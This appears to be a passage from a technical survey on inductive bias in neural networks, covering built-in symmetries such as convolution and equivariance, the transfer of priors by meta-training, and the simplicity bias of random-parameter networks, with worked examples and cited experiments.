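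The number of parameters is the crudest of these measures. It ignores precision, although a single parameter with enough digits can store any finite list of labels, whereas a description length counts every digit. It also treats all formulas with the same number of parameters as equally simple. Grünwald describes a test by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws relating physical intensity to sensation, Stevens's y = axᵇ and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b), each with added noise. Both have two parameters. When the researchers fitted both laws to many samples of four points generated from Fechner's law, Stevens's law fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials. Counting parameters gives no reason to prefer either law, but the later form of MDL gives Stevens's law a larger penalty because it is more flexible, and chooses Fechner's when the two fit equally well.

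## Locality and invariance, built in or learned from data

Designers of neural networks for images and molecules usually start from facts about the inputs rather than a general measure of simplicity. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to belong together, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. Designers can build such facts into the network's architecture, which is its pattern of connections, or let the network learn them from data.

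### One convolutional layer

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose a layer computes ten numbers, called channels, at each pixel position, for a total of 10,240 outputs. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all 3,072 inputs. A convolutional layer adds two assumptions. The first, locality, is that each output depends only on the 3 × 3 pixels around its position, which hold 27 numbers. The second, weight sharing, is that each channel uses one set of 27 weights, called a filter, at every position.

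| Layer | Inputs per output | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 | 31,457,280 |
| Local, with separate weights at each position | 27 | 276,480 |
| Convolutional | 27 | 270 |

Locality reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 114, and sharing reduces it by a further 1,024.

Because the filters are the same everywhere, shifting the image shifts the outputs by the same amount, so the layer is equivariant to translation. If a later layer averages each channel over all positions, the result is invariant and reflects how strongly a pattern is present but not where it is. In practice the equivariance is only approximate. Most networks surround the image with zeros so that filters can operate at the edges, and those zeros carry information about position.

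Every convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest are tied together. A wide enough fully connected network could therefore learn to convolve. Whether it does so from a reasonable amount of data depends on the training procedure.

### Symmetry as a restriction on hypotheses

A symmetry of a problem is a group of transformations that leave the correct answer unchanged. A group includes the transformation that does nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. The orbit of an input x is the set of inputs that the group can turn x into. A hypothesis f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g, which means f is constant on each orbit. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x).

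In the three-bit example, suppose that swapping x2 and x3 never changes the label. The swap pairs 001 with 010 and 101 with 110 and leaves the other four inputs unchanged. This gives six orbits, so 2⁶ = 64 of the 256 functions are invariant. The sample includes 101→1, so an invariant hypothesis must also give 1 on 110, which reduces the version space from eight hypotheses to four: "x1", "x1 and not (x2 and x3)", "x1 or (x2 and x3)", and "either x1 or (x2 and x3), but not both". These hypotheses disagree on 011 and 111, and the symmetry gives no reason to prefer any of them. Invariance is a restriction bias, and a learner still needs some preference among the remaining hypotheses.

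Now suppose the designer assumes that rotating the bits leaves the label unchanged. Then 001 and 100 must have the same label, but the sample labels them 0 and 1, so no invariant hypothesis fits. A designer who is unsure of a symmetry can turn the restriction into a preference by ranking every invariant function above all others. An order-based learner with this ranking picks an invariant function as long as one fits the data.

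### Learners that treat rotated inputs alike

A learner can have a symmetry even if the hypotheses it returns have none. Apply a transformation g to every training input, train the learner, and apply g to the test input too. If the prediction is the same as it would have been without g, the learner is equivariant under g. (For a random learner, the predictions need only have the same distribution.)

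Such a learner cannot favour a hypothesis over its transformed copy. Suppose the sample is 000→0 and 111→1. Swapping the second and third bits leaves this sample unchanged but turns the hypothesis "x2" into "x3". A learner that is equivariant under the swap must return the two hypotheses equally often, so a deterministic learner can return neither. A posterior sampler is equivariant if its prior gives each hypothesis and its transformed copies the same probability.

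Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, showed how many extra examples this symmetry can require when only a few input features matter. Rotating a list of features replaces each one with a mixture of several, so a learner that is equivariant under rotations has no bias toward the original features over mixtures of them. Ng proved that for every such learner there is a problem with n features in which the label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to n/ε to reach an error of ε. A good feature selection method needs only about log n examples.

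Ng also compared two logistic regression learners that have the same hypotheses but different regularisers. Both give the label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)). The L2 learner penalises the sum of the squared weights in θ, and the L1 learner penalises the sum of their absolute values. Rotating θ along with the inputs changes neither θ·x nor the sum of squares, so the L2 learner is equivariant. The L1 penalty depends on the direction of θ. If θ has length 1, the penalty is 1 when θ uses a single feature and about 31.6 when it spreads evenly over 1,000 features. Ng trained both learners on 100 examples with up to 1,000 features, only one of which was relevant. As the number of features grew, the L1 learner's error stayed low, while the L2 learner's rose quickly towards 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

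The same symmetry applies to fully connected networks that start from Gaussian random weights and train by gradient descent. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) used this symmetry to show that convolutional networks can learn from fewer examples. In a simple case that illustrates the method, each input has d coordinates, one of which is +1 or −1 and the rest 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate.

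1. A learner that is equivariant under rotations and reflections can use only the inner products between inputs, because these determine a set of vectors up to rotation and reflection.
2. If the sample has fewer than d/2 examples, then with probability at least 1/2 the nonzero coordinate of the test input is one that never appeared in training.
3. The inner product of that test input with every training input is then 0, whether its label is +1 or −1.
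4. The learner is therefore wrong half the time on such inputs, so its overall error is at least 1/4.

A layer that shares one weight across all coordinates needs only one example, because it only has to learn the sign of that weight.

Their main theorem concerns inputs of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, labeled by whether the first d have a larger sum of squares than the last d. Rotation does not change the distribution of these inputs, so a learner that is equivariant under rotations and reflections must learn every rotated version of the rule equally well. The number of substantially different versions grows exponentially in d², and each label supplies at most one bit, so the learner needs at least on the order of d² examples to get below some fixed error. A two-layer convolutional network that pools over blocks of the input needs a number of examples that does not depend on d. This task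 is hard for every learner with the symmetry, whatever the network's depth, width or learning rates, whereas Ng's hard problem may differ from one learner to another.

Some common training methods break the rotational symmetry. Adam, for example, scales the step separately for each weight. But a fully connected network trained with Adam performs equally well if we scramble the pixels of all images in the same way, so it starts with no bias towards patterns of neighbouring pixels. Li and colleagues studied the task of telling whether the two white pixels in a one-dimensional image of d pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any learner whose performance doesn't depend on the order of the pixels needs at least d/10 examples to reach an average error of 1/4. With 1,000 pixels, that means at least 100 examples, whereas seven are enough to give a convolutional network a 95 per cent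 probability of making no errors.

These tasks suit convolution by design. Li and colleagues found the same advantage in an experiment with real photographs, but the labels were again artificial, recording which of two colour channels had the larger norm. The theorems show that the gap can be very large, but not how large it is for recognising ordinary objects.

### How much data a symmetry saves

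A designer can make any predictor f invariant by averaging its outputs over all transformed versions of each input. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) showed that if the target is invariant and the transformations do not change the distribution of inputs, this averaging reduces the expected squared error by exactly the mean squared difference between f and the averaged predictor.

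For linear regression on d independent Gaussian features with n > d + 1 examples, the expected reduction is

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and dim A is the number of independent directions in weight space that averaging removes. Let d = 100, n = 200 and σ² = 1. Without averaging, the error in excess of the noise is about 1.01. If the target is invariant under every reordering of the features, all the weights must be equal, so dim A = 99 and averaging removes 1.00 of the 1.01. If the only symmetry is a reflection of the first feature, dim A = 1 and averaging removes 0.01.

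Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for smooth targets on a curved space of dimension d. With a finite group G, the excess error of an invariant kernel method is at most proportional to

(σ² · vol / (n·|G|))^(s/(s + d/2)),

where vol is the volume of the space, |G| the number of transformations and s a measure of the target's smoothness. Since n appears only in the product n·|G|, each example does the work of |G| examples. If the labels are unaffected by quarter turns, |G| is 4, and 250 examples are worth 1,000. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. For a continuous group, such as all rotations, the dimension d can fall as well, which improves the exponent.

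*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) finds that the saving approaches the full factor of |G| only as the sample grows, so reaching it may take a lot of data. These results also concern kernel methods, and whether they carry over to ordinary neural networks is an empirical question.

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this with small networks that classify points in a ring by angle. The labels form a pattern of n petals, so rotating a point by 1/n of a turn does not change its label. Adly measured how many examples each network needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy, then estimated how fast the saving from building in the symmetry grew as n increased from 1 to 12. Theory predicts a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale. The estimate was 1.28, but the more cautious interval ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with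 a finer range of sample sizes gave −0.82, so the evidence for the predicted slope is very weak. A clearer result was that networks that averaged over the same number of rotations at the wrong angles did worse than networks with no constraint, so the benefit depends on building in the right symmetry.

### Predicting generated images from two constraints

Locality and equivariance can sometimes predict in detail what a trained network will do. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. During training, the network learns a score function, which gives the direction to move each pixel. On a finite training set, the score function with the lowest possible training loss turns every starting image into one of the training images, yet real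 models produce new images.

Kamb and Ganguli asked which score function comes closest to the ideal one if it must be local and equivariant. The answer has an explicit formula. At a stage where the original image has shrunk by a factor √α and the noise has variance 1 − α, the score at pixel x of a noisy image φ is

Σ w(p) · (√α·p₀ − φ(x)) / (1 − α).

The sum runs over all patches p, from any position in any training image, and p₀ is the centre pixel of p. The weights w(p) sum to 1 and are largest for the patches most like the noisy patch around x. Each pixel's value therefore moves towards the centre values of similar training patches, and distant pixels can move towards values from different training images.

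Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of the training images. Locality alone would allow mixtures of training patches, each kept at its original position. Together, they allow mosaics of training patches taken from any position. For example, if the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 × 3, the formula generates every black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

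The researchers trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and UNets, on four sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. They gave the formula and each trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. For the better-predicted network on each dataset, the median r², the share of variation the formula accounted for, was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of an image develop without information about how many legs already exist.

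The prediction depends partly on the trained networks, because the researchers measured them to set the patch size at each stage. A UNet trained on faces matched a version of the formula without equivariance better than the equivariant version. A UNet can use information from the whole image, including the borders, to determine a pixel's position, which is useful when eyes and mouths are always in similar places. For a UNet with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image directly, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the formula that reproduces training images.

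The constraints exclude the function with the lowest training loss, and the closest function they allow predicts the trained network's behavior well. This explanation does not use a ranking of hypotheses.

### Does built-in symmetry still pay?

Convolution dominated image recognition in the 2010s. In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to relate every patch to every other, with little built-in locality. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million images, and better after training on hundreds of millions. Designers also came to rely on data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of training examples, such as shifted or rotated images, with the same labels. In 2024, AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, replaced the built-in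 equivariance of AlphaFold 2 with data augmentation.

These successes suggested that built-in symmetry is useful mainly when data are scarce. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this on simulated collisions of rigid objects in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). They compared a standard transformer with a similar one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and translations. With little data, the equivariant model had a large advantage, but the standard model caught up when trained with data augmentation for enough passes through the data. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model still had about half the loss at every computation budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The advantage might be smaller in practice, because the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. The largest language models of the time used about a million times more computation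 than the largest budget in the study.

In that comparison, the loss of the two models fell at similar rates as computation increased. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found different rates in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), where networks predicted the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The loss was proportional to C^(−γ), where C is computation. The exponent γ was 0.14 for a network without rotational symmetry and between 0.17 and 0.40 for three networks with it. Ten times more computation would therefore cut the loss by 28 per cent for the first network and by 60 per cent for the best of the others. Augmentation did not improve the exponent.

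If this holds generally, built-in symmetry helps more at larger scales. However, the four networks differed in more than their symmetry, for example in how many atoms' states each message between atoms could combine. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also improved the exponent within a single design by giving it more detailed geometric features, but every version was equivariant. The evidence for a constant advantage is stronger than the evidence for a growing one, because Brehmer and colleagues compared two more closely matched networks.

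A third option is to train an ordinary network towards equivariance. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh penalised predictions that did not rotate correctly and found no change in the exponent for computation. *TransIP*, the method in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), instead trains a transformer's internal representations to respond correctly to rotation. On molecules from the same collection, it performed about as well as leading equivariant networks and 40 to 60 per cent better than augmentation alone. Results from a simple penalty on the outputs may therefore understate what training can achieve.

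Even a better exponent does not guarantee better results on a small dataset. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes cases where a network with built-in symmetry improves faster as data accumulate but, contrary to the usual expectation, augmentation gives higher accuracy when data are scarce.

Learning a symmetry from data also requires a suitable architecture. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes, represented as sets of points, using a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. The networks learned invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of scale most easily. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that distort angles were hardest, even with many copies. Rotations probably suit transformers because attention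 compares points through weighted products of their coordinates, and ordinary inner products do not change when the whole shape rotates. After training with 16 rotated copies per shape, attention patterns hardly changed when new shapes were rotated. So a network without built-in rotational symmetry can still have a bias towards learning it.

### Transferring a prior by training

Training can also give a model a bias that has no obvious counterpart in its architecture. GPT-2's preference for repetitive sequences came mostly from training on text. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) chose a bias in advance and then trained a network to have it.

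The prior they started from covers formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One example is an A, then one or more Cs, then either F or B. Rules that combine fewer basic operations have a higher prior probability, so this is a simplicity bias measured by description length in a particular set of operations. The transfer works as follows:

1. Draw a language from the prior, and draw two sets of strings from the language.
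2. Copy the network and train the copy to predict the next symbol in the first set.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the second set.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy, trained in the same way, would make fewer errors.
5. Repeat with many other languages.

McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages that were not used in this process, with between 1 and 10,000 strings from each. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner that searches explicitly for rules, while the same network with ordinary random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days per language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes. The network could also learn from 8.5 million words of English speech to children, which was too much for the Bayesian learner to process. The transfer worked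 less well with transformers than with the older recurrent network used in these tests, so the architecture still mattered.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that this procedure only chooses favourable starting weights rather than installing a prior. The objective that the network minimises on a new language stays the same. They also found that, unlike a true Bayesian learner, the network overfits and generalises poorly to unseen data.

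The starting weights are an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense because they affect which hypothesis the network reaches. The claim that they act as a prior is stronger, and matching a Bayesian learner's average score is not enough to establish it. The ratio test for posterior samplers would be more informative, but every run begins from the same learned weights, so the test needs some other source of randomness between runs, such as the order of the examples.

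## Which functions random network parameters produce

Most networks start from random weights, which are more likely to produce some functions than others. This is because many weight settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes each parameter setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. With this map, a probability distribution over parameters gives a prior over functions, where P(f) is the probability that a θ drawn from this distribution produces f.

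A perceptron with three weights and no threshold is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. Of the eight functions that fit the earlier three-bit sample, it can produce only three. The table gives each one's prior probability, and its share of the three functions' total, when the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian centred on zero or from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1.

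| Function | Prior, Gaussian | Share | Prior, uniform | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.7% | 43% | 2.1% | 33% |
| x1 and not x2 | 2.1% | 33% | 2.1% | 33% |
| x1 and not (x2 and x3) | 1.5% | 23% | 2.1% | 33% |

To compute "x1", the first weight has to outweigh the other two together, and Gaussian draws produce one large weight and two small ones more often than uniform draws do. So of the three functions, the Gaussian perceptron most often computes the one with the shortest formula, while the uniform perceptron computes each equally often. The shares are also the probabilities that a learner called guess and check outputs each function. This learner draws parameters at random until the network fits the sample, which amounts to sampling from the posterior with prior P(f).

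### Why probable functions are simple

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a general reason to expect simple functions from such a prior. They consider any computable map from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs. For a network, the "inputs" are parameter settings, stored with finite precision, and the "outputs" are functions written as strings of bits. The argument has four steps:

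1. A short program can run the map on every input and tabulate the probability P(x) of each output x. It needs only the map and the number of inputs.
2. With the table in hand, a standard code gives each output a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so frequent outputs have short codewords.
3. The tabulating program and the codeword together describe x. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, given the map, is therefore at most log₂(1/P(x)) plus a constant.
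4. If the map itself is much simpler than a typical output, it adds little to the description, so P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + constant).

Since nobody can compute K in general, Dingle and colleagues replace it with a computable measure K̃ and use the approximation

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. A function that is 10 bits more complex then has a ceiling on its probability about 1,000 times lower, if a is 1.

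This is only an upper bound, because the argument shows that a high-probability function has a short description, not that every function with a short description has high probability. A one-line program can compute parity, which is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, but no perceptron can, so parity has probability zero for a perceptron. Levin's coding theorem for universal machines also bounds the probability from below, because the short program is one of the machine's possible inputs. A network's parameters may not be able to encode that program.

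The bound determines which way any preference must point, but it does not show that networks have one, because a map that produced every output equally often would also satisfy it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) finds that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Such inputs are scarce, so these outputs have little probability in total. Random parameters will therefore usually produce a function whose probability is near the bound, even if most functions have probabilities far below it.

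### Networks with seven input bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the preference in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The units were ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one output for each input, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

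The main complexity measure comes from Lempel–Ziv compression. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest that has not appeared before. A repetitive string needs few pieces. The measure averages the number of pieces from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplies that average by the logarithm of the string's length. That logarithm is 7 here, and the two constant functions get the minimum score of 7.

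Every function that appeared often had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The probability of the r-th most frequent function was close to 1/(88.7r), so the most frequent one had a probability of about 1 per cent. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Valle Pérez and colleagues conclude that probabilities vary over 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can show only the first ten of these, and the rest are extrapolated from the fitted curve. Changing the distribution of the parameters made very little difference.

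They found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 photographs. They estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, a formula for the joint distribution of outputs in an infinitely wide network with random weights. The more probable labellings had fewer images close to a boundary between the two labels.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that the preference exists in a simple case, a perceptron with n binary inputs and no threshold. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, the number of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. In the proof, they first draw the sizes of the weights and then their signs. For any given sizes, the 2ⁿ patterns of signs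 are equally likely, and each produces a different count.

Because each count of 1s is equally likely, a function is more probable on average when fewer functions share its count. With seven inputs, the one function with no 1s has probability 1/128. The seven perceptron functions with a single 1 share another 1/128. Far more functions have 64 of each label, and they also share 1/128. The perceptron therefore favours functions with low entropy, meaning that nearly all inputs get the same label. The shape of the weight distribution only moves probability between functions with the same count, which is how the Gaussian and uniform perceptrons above can differ. Among functions with the same count, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues often found a further preference for low Lempel–Ziv complexity. For example, the seven most probable functions with 64 ones under Gaussian weights were the ones that copy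 a single input bit.

Adding ReLU layers to a very wide network provably strengthens the preference for low entropy, and in the limit of many layers the two constant functions have nearly all the probability. This simplicity bias does not help with tasks where both labels are common. The theorem also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If they use −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a threshold always gives opposite inputs opposite labels, so it outputs exactly 64 ones. The preference for low entropy returns once the network has hidden layers.

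### Weakening the preference

These results do not show that the preference makes trained networks generalise, since another property of the networks could be responsible. To test whether it does, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, needed networks of the same design with a weaker preference. They used a network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. When the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ_w, is large, such a network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The researchers varied σ_w from 1 to 8 and drew 100 million parameter settings to estimate the prior. In ReLU networks, by contrast, changing σ_w barely affected the prior.

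They then trained networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 generalised much better than those with σ_w = 8. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks learned more complex ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

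Even with σ_w = 8, where the preference for simplicity was weaker, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.9, raising the complexity by 100 bits makes the total probability 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as large, although each of the more complex functions is far less likely than any simple one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution over complexity for σ_w = 1 and one weighted heavily towards complex functions for σ_w = 8.

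In another test, they discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit above the target's complexity, the uniform learner's error grew steadily. The error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed, because this network seldom returned complex functions. A preference for simple functions can thus have the same effect as a restriction to them, as Wilson argued with penalised polynomials.

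Changing σ_w also changes where gradient descent starts and how signals travel through the layers, so part of the damage might come from training rather than from the prior. However, the researchers predicted the complexity of the trained networks without training any. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples, averaged over the five most accurate functions at that level. The predictions followed the main trends for both values of σ_w, across several targets and sample sizes, which counts against training as the main explanation. They cover only how complex the returned functions are, not which functions are returned.

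A larger σ_w and more layers again led to worse generalisation in larger networks on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers could not calculate the full prediction in these experiments.

The preference for simple functions can disappear. Yang and Salman reported in 2019 that some settings give networks in which all functions seem equally likely. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues traced this to settings deep in the chaotic regime, which tanh networks can reach and ReLU networks most likely cannot. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues compared random-weight networks with different activation functions (the rule that each unit applies to its total input), measuring complexity by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. ReLU networks favoured simple functions whatever the size of their weights.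 With other activations, such as sine waves, larger weights led to more complex functions, and a designer could build a network that prefers almost any level of complexity. Simplicity bias therefore comes from particular components, such as ReLUs, rather than from neural networks in general.

### Is Lempel–Ziv complexity a good enough measure?

Lempel–Ziv compression detects repeated stretches and little else. It would assign high complexity to the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them. Critics can therefore object that the experiments provide no evidence about Kolmogorov complexity.

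The compressor's errors are mostly overestimates of complexity, though. If it shortens a string a lot, the string has a short description, which is the compressed version plus the decompressor. The finding that frequent functions are simple therefore doesn't depend on having a good compressor, but the claim that rare functions are complex does, because some of them may have patterns that the compressor misses.

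Strings of 128 bits are also too short for Kolmogorov complexity to be very informative, because its value depends on the programming language. A safer interpretation of the results is that random parameters favor functions that are simple by the Lempel–Ziv measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried four other measures: entropy, the size of the shortest Boolean expression they could find, and two measures of how often the output changes when a few input bits change. Frequent functions scored low on all four.

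These measures correlate but are not interchangeable. The string 101010… has maximum entropy and a very low Lempel–Ziv score. Parity has a short program, but its output changes whenever any single input bit does, so it is maximally complex when measured by sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s to check that the networks were not merely favouring functions that output mostly one value. The error still rose with Lempel–Ziv complexity.

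They also found that the network did better than chance on some targets with the maximum Lempel–Ziv score. They had generated these targets by drawing random parameters for the same network, so the targets were ones that its prior makes likely. On truly random targets, the network did no better than chance. The way the targets were generated is a more modest explanation than the one they suggest, which is that the network is biased towards a deeper kind of simplicity than the compressor measures.

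### Does training sample from this prior?

The prior P(f) describes networks before training. It would also describe the outcome of training if gradient descent returned each function that fits the data with a probability proportional to P(f), as guess and check does. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on seven-bit functions. They trained networks on random sets of 118 of the 128 inputs, which leave 1,024 fitting functions, and compared how often training returned each function with the probability a Gaussian process assigned to it. The frequencies and probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter.

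Two details weaken this result. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent failed to fit the training data, so the researchers used Adam and a variant that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. Agreement was good when the Gaussian process assumed a standard deviation of 10 for the weights, but significantly worse with 1. The researchers also averaged over training sets, so the comparison cannot serve as the ratio test for posterior samplers.

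Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis extended the comparison to image datasets and several architectures in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They found that the two sets of probabilities agree to a first approximation, but do not rule out smaller effects of the optimiser. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko object that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that do not directly apply to practical networks.

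Chiang and colleagues proposed a weaker claim in 2022, called the volume hypothesis. It holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that do not. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they are much more common. Direct tests have given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) ran guess and check with up to 32 training examples and found that it generalised worse than stochastic gradient descent. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes on larger datasets, and found that in many cases the typical fitting network did as well as a carefully trained one.

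Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. Guess and check becomes hopeless as the sample grows, because a random network almost never fits. They instead studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, and estimated how many of the 2^75,958 or more weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, wanders through the weight settings by flipping a few at a time:

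1. It keeps a running estimate of the number of settings for each combination of accuracies.
2. It accepts a move with a probability that is lower the more settings it believes the new combination has.
3. After each step it raises the estimate for the combination it is in, which discourages it from returning.
4. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, it shrinks the size of the adjustments and carries on until they are tiny. The estimates are then accurate relative to one another.

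The largest runs took almost four weeks. The researchers used three architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). They compared the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting networks with the accuracy after training by full-batch and stochastic gradient descent. The table gives the range over all cases.

| Training images | Typical fitting network | Trained network | Advantage of training, in percentage points |
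|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5–33.4% | 46.2–61.2% | 16.7–30.2 |
| 300 | 61.5–70.5% | 67.6–84.1% | 6.1–16.6 |
| 600 | 65.6–77.1% | 71.0–89.0% | 5.4–13.5 |

The advantage of training was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all twelve comparisons, although in four it rose between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's own bias is essential when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows.

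Part of the decline may come from measuring it as a gap in accuracy, which can't be as large when both accuracies are high. The ratio of errors rose on MNIST but fell on Fashion-MNIST. With 30 MNIST images, the typical fitting network made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many. The experiment gives good evidence that random fitting networks generalise far better than chance and that training adds a substantial further bias at these sample sizes. It gives weaker evidence that this extra bias fades. The networks were also small, with binary weights, and even a perfect match in accuracy would not mean that training and random sampling return the same functions.

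### The smallest weights that compute a function

A recent theorem does concern true Kolmogorov complexity, but it is about the smallest weights for a function and not about random ones. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers again and again, extend their working memory by one position at each step, and decide for themselves when to stop. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and lies between fixed limits, but the network may be as wide as necessary. Let N(f) be the smallest value of Σ|θᵢ|^p, for some fixed p ≥ 1, among all such networks that compute the function f. With p = 2, this is the quantity that the common technique of weight decay pushes down during training. The theorem states that

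N(f)/δ^p ~ K(f)/log₂K(f) as K(f) → ∞,

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. It covers every function from strings to strings that some program computes and that always gives an answer. Despite the title, the norm matches the complexity divided by its logarithm.

The logarithm comes from the number of bits needed to record where the nonzero weights are. Each nonzero weight adds at least δ^p to the sum, so a network with a small norm has few nonzero weights. A program can describe a network with k nonzero weights by listing their positions, at about log₂k bits each, and their values, which take far fewer bits. So K(f) is at most about k log₂k, and k must be at least about K(f)/log₂K(f). For the other direction, Musat encodes the shortest program for f in the pattern of zeros and δs in a large matrix, and adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program.

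The match can be poor at realistic sizes. For a program of a million bits, the limiting formula gives about 50,000 weights of size δ, while the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000. A ratio that tends to 1 also need not preserve the order of functions with similar complexity. A learner that always returned the smallest-norm function that fits the data would be order-based, apart from ties, but its ranking is only guaranteed to agree with program length where the lengths differ a lot.

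The theorem also does not establish whether training finds the smallest weights, as Musat acknowledges. It describes the best possible solution under weight decay of the right strength, but gradient descent may stop at a different one. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks that run their layers only once, because they cannot carry out arbitrary programs.

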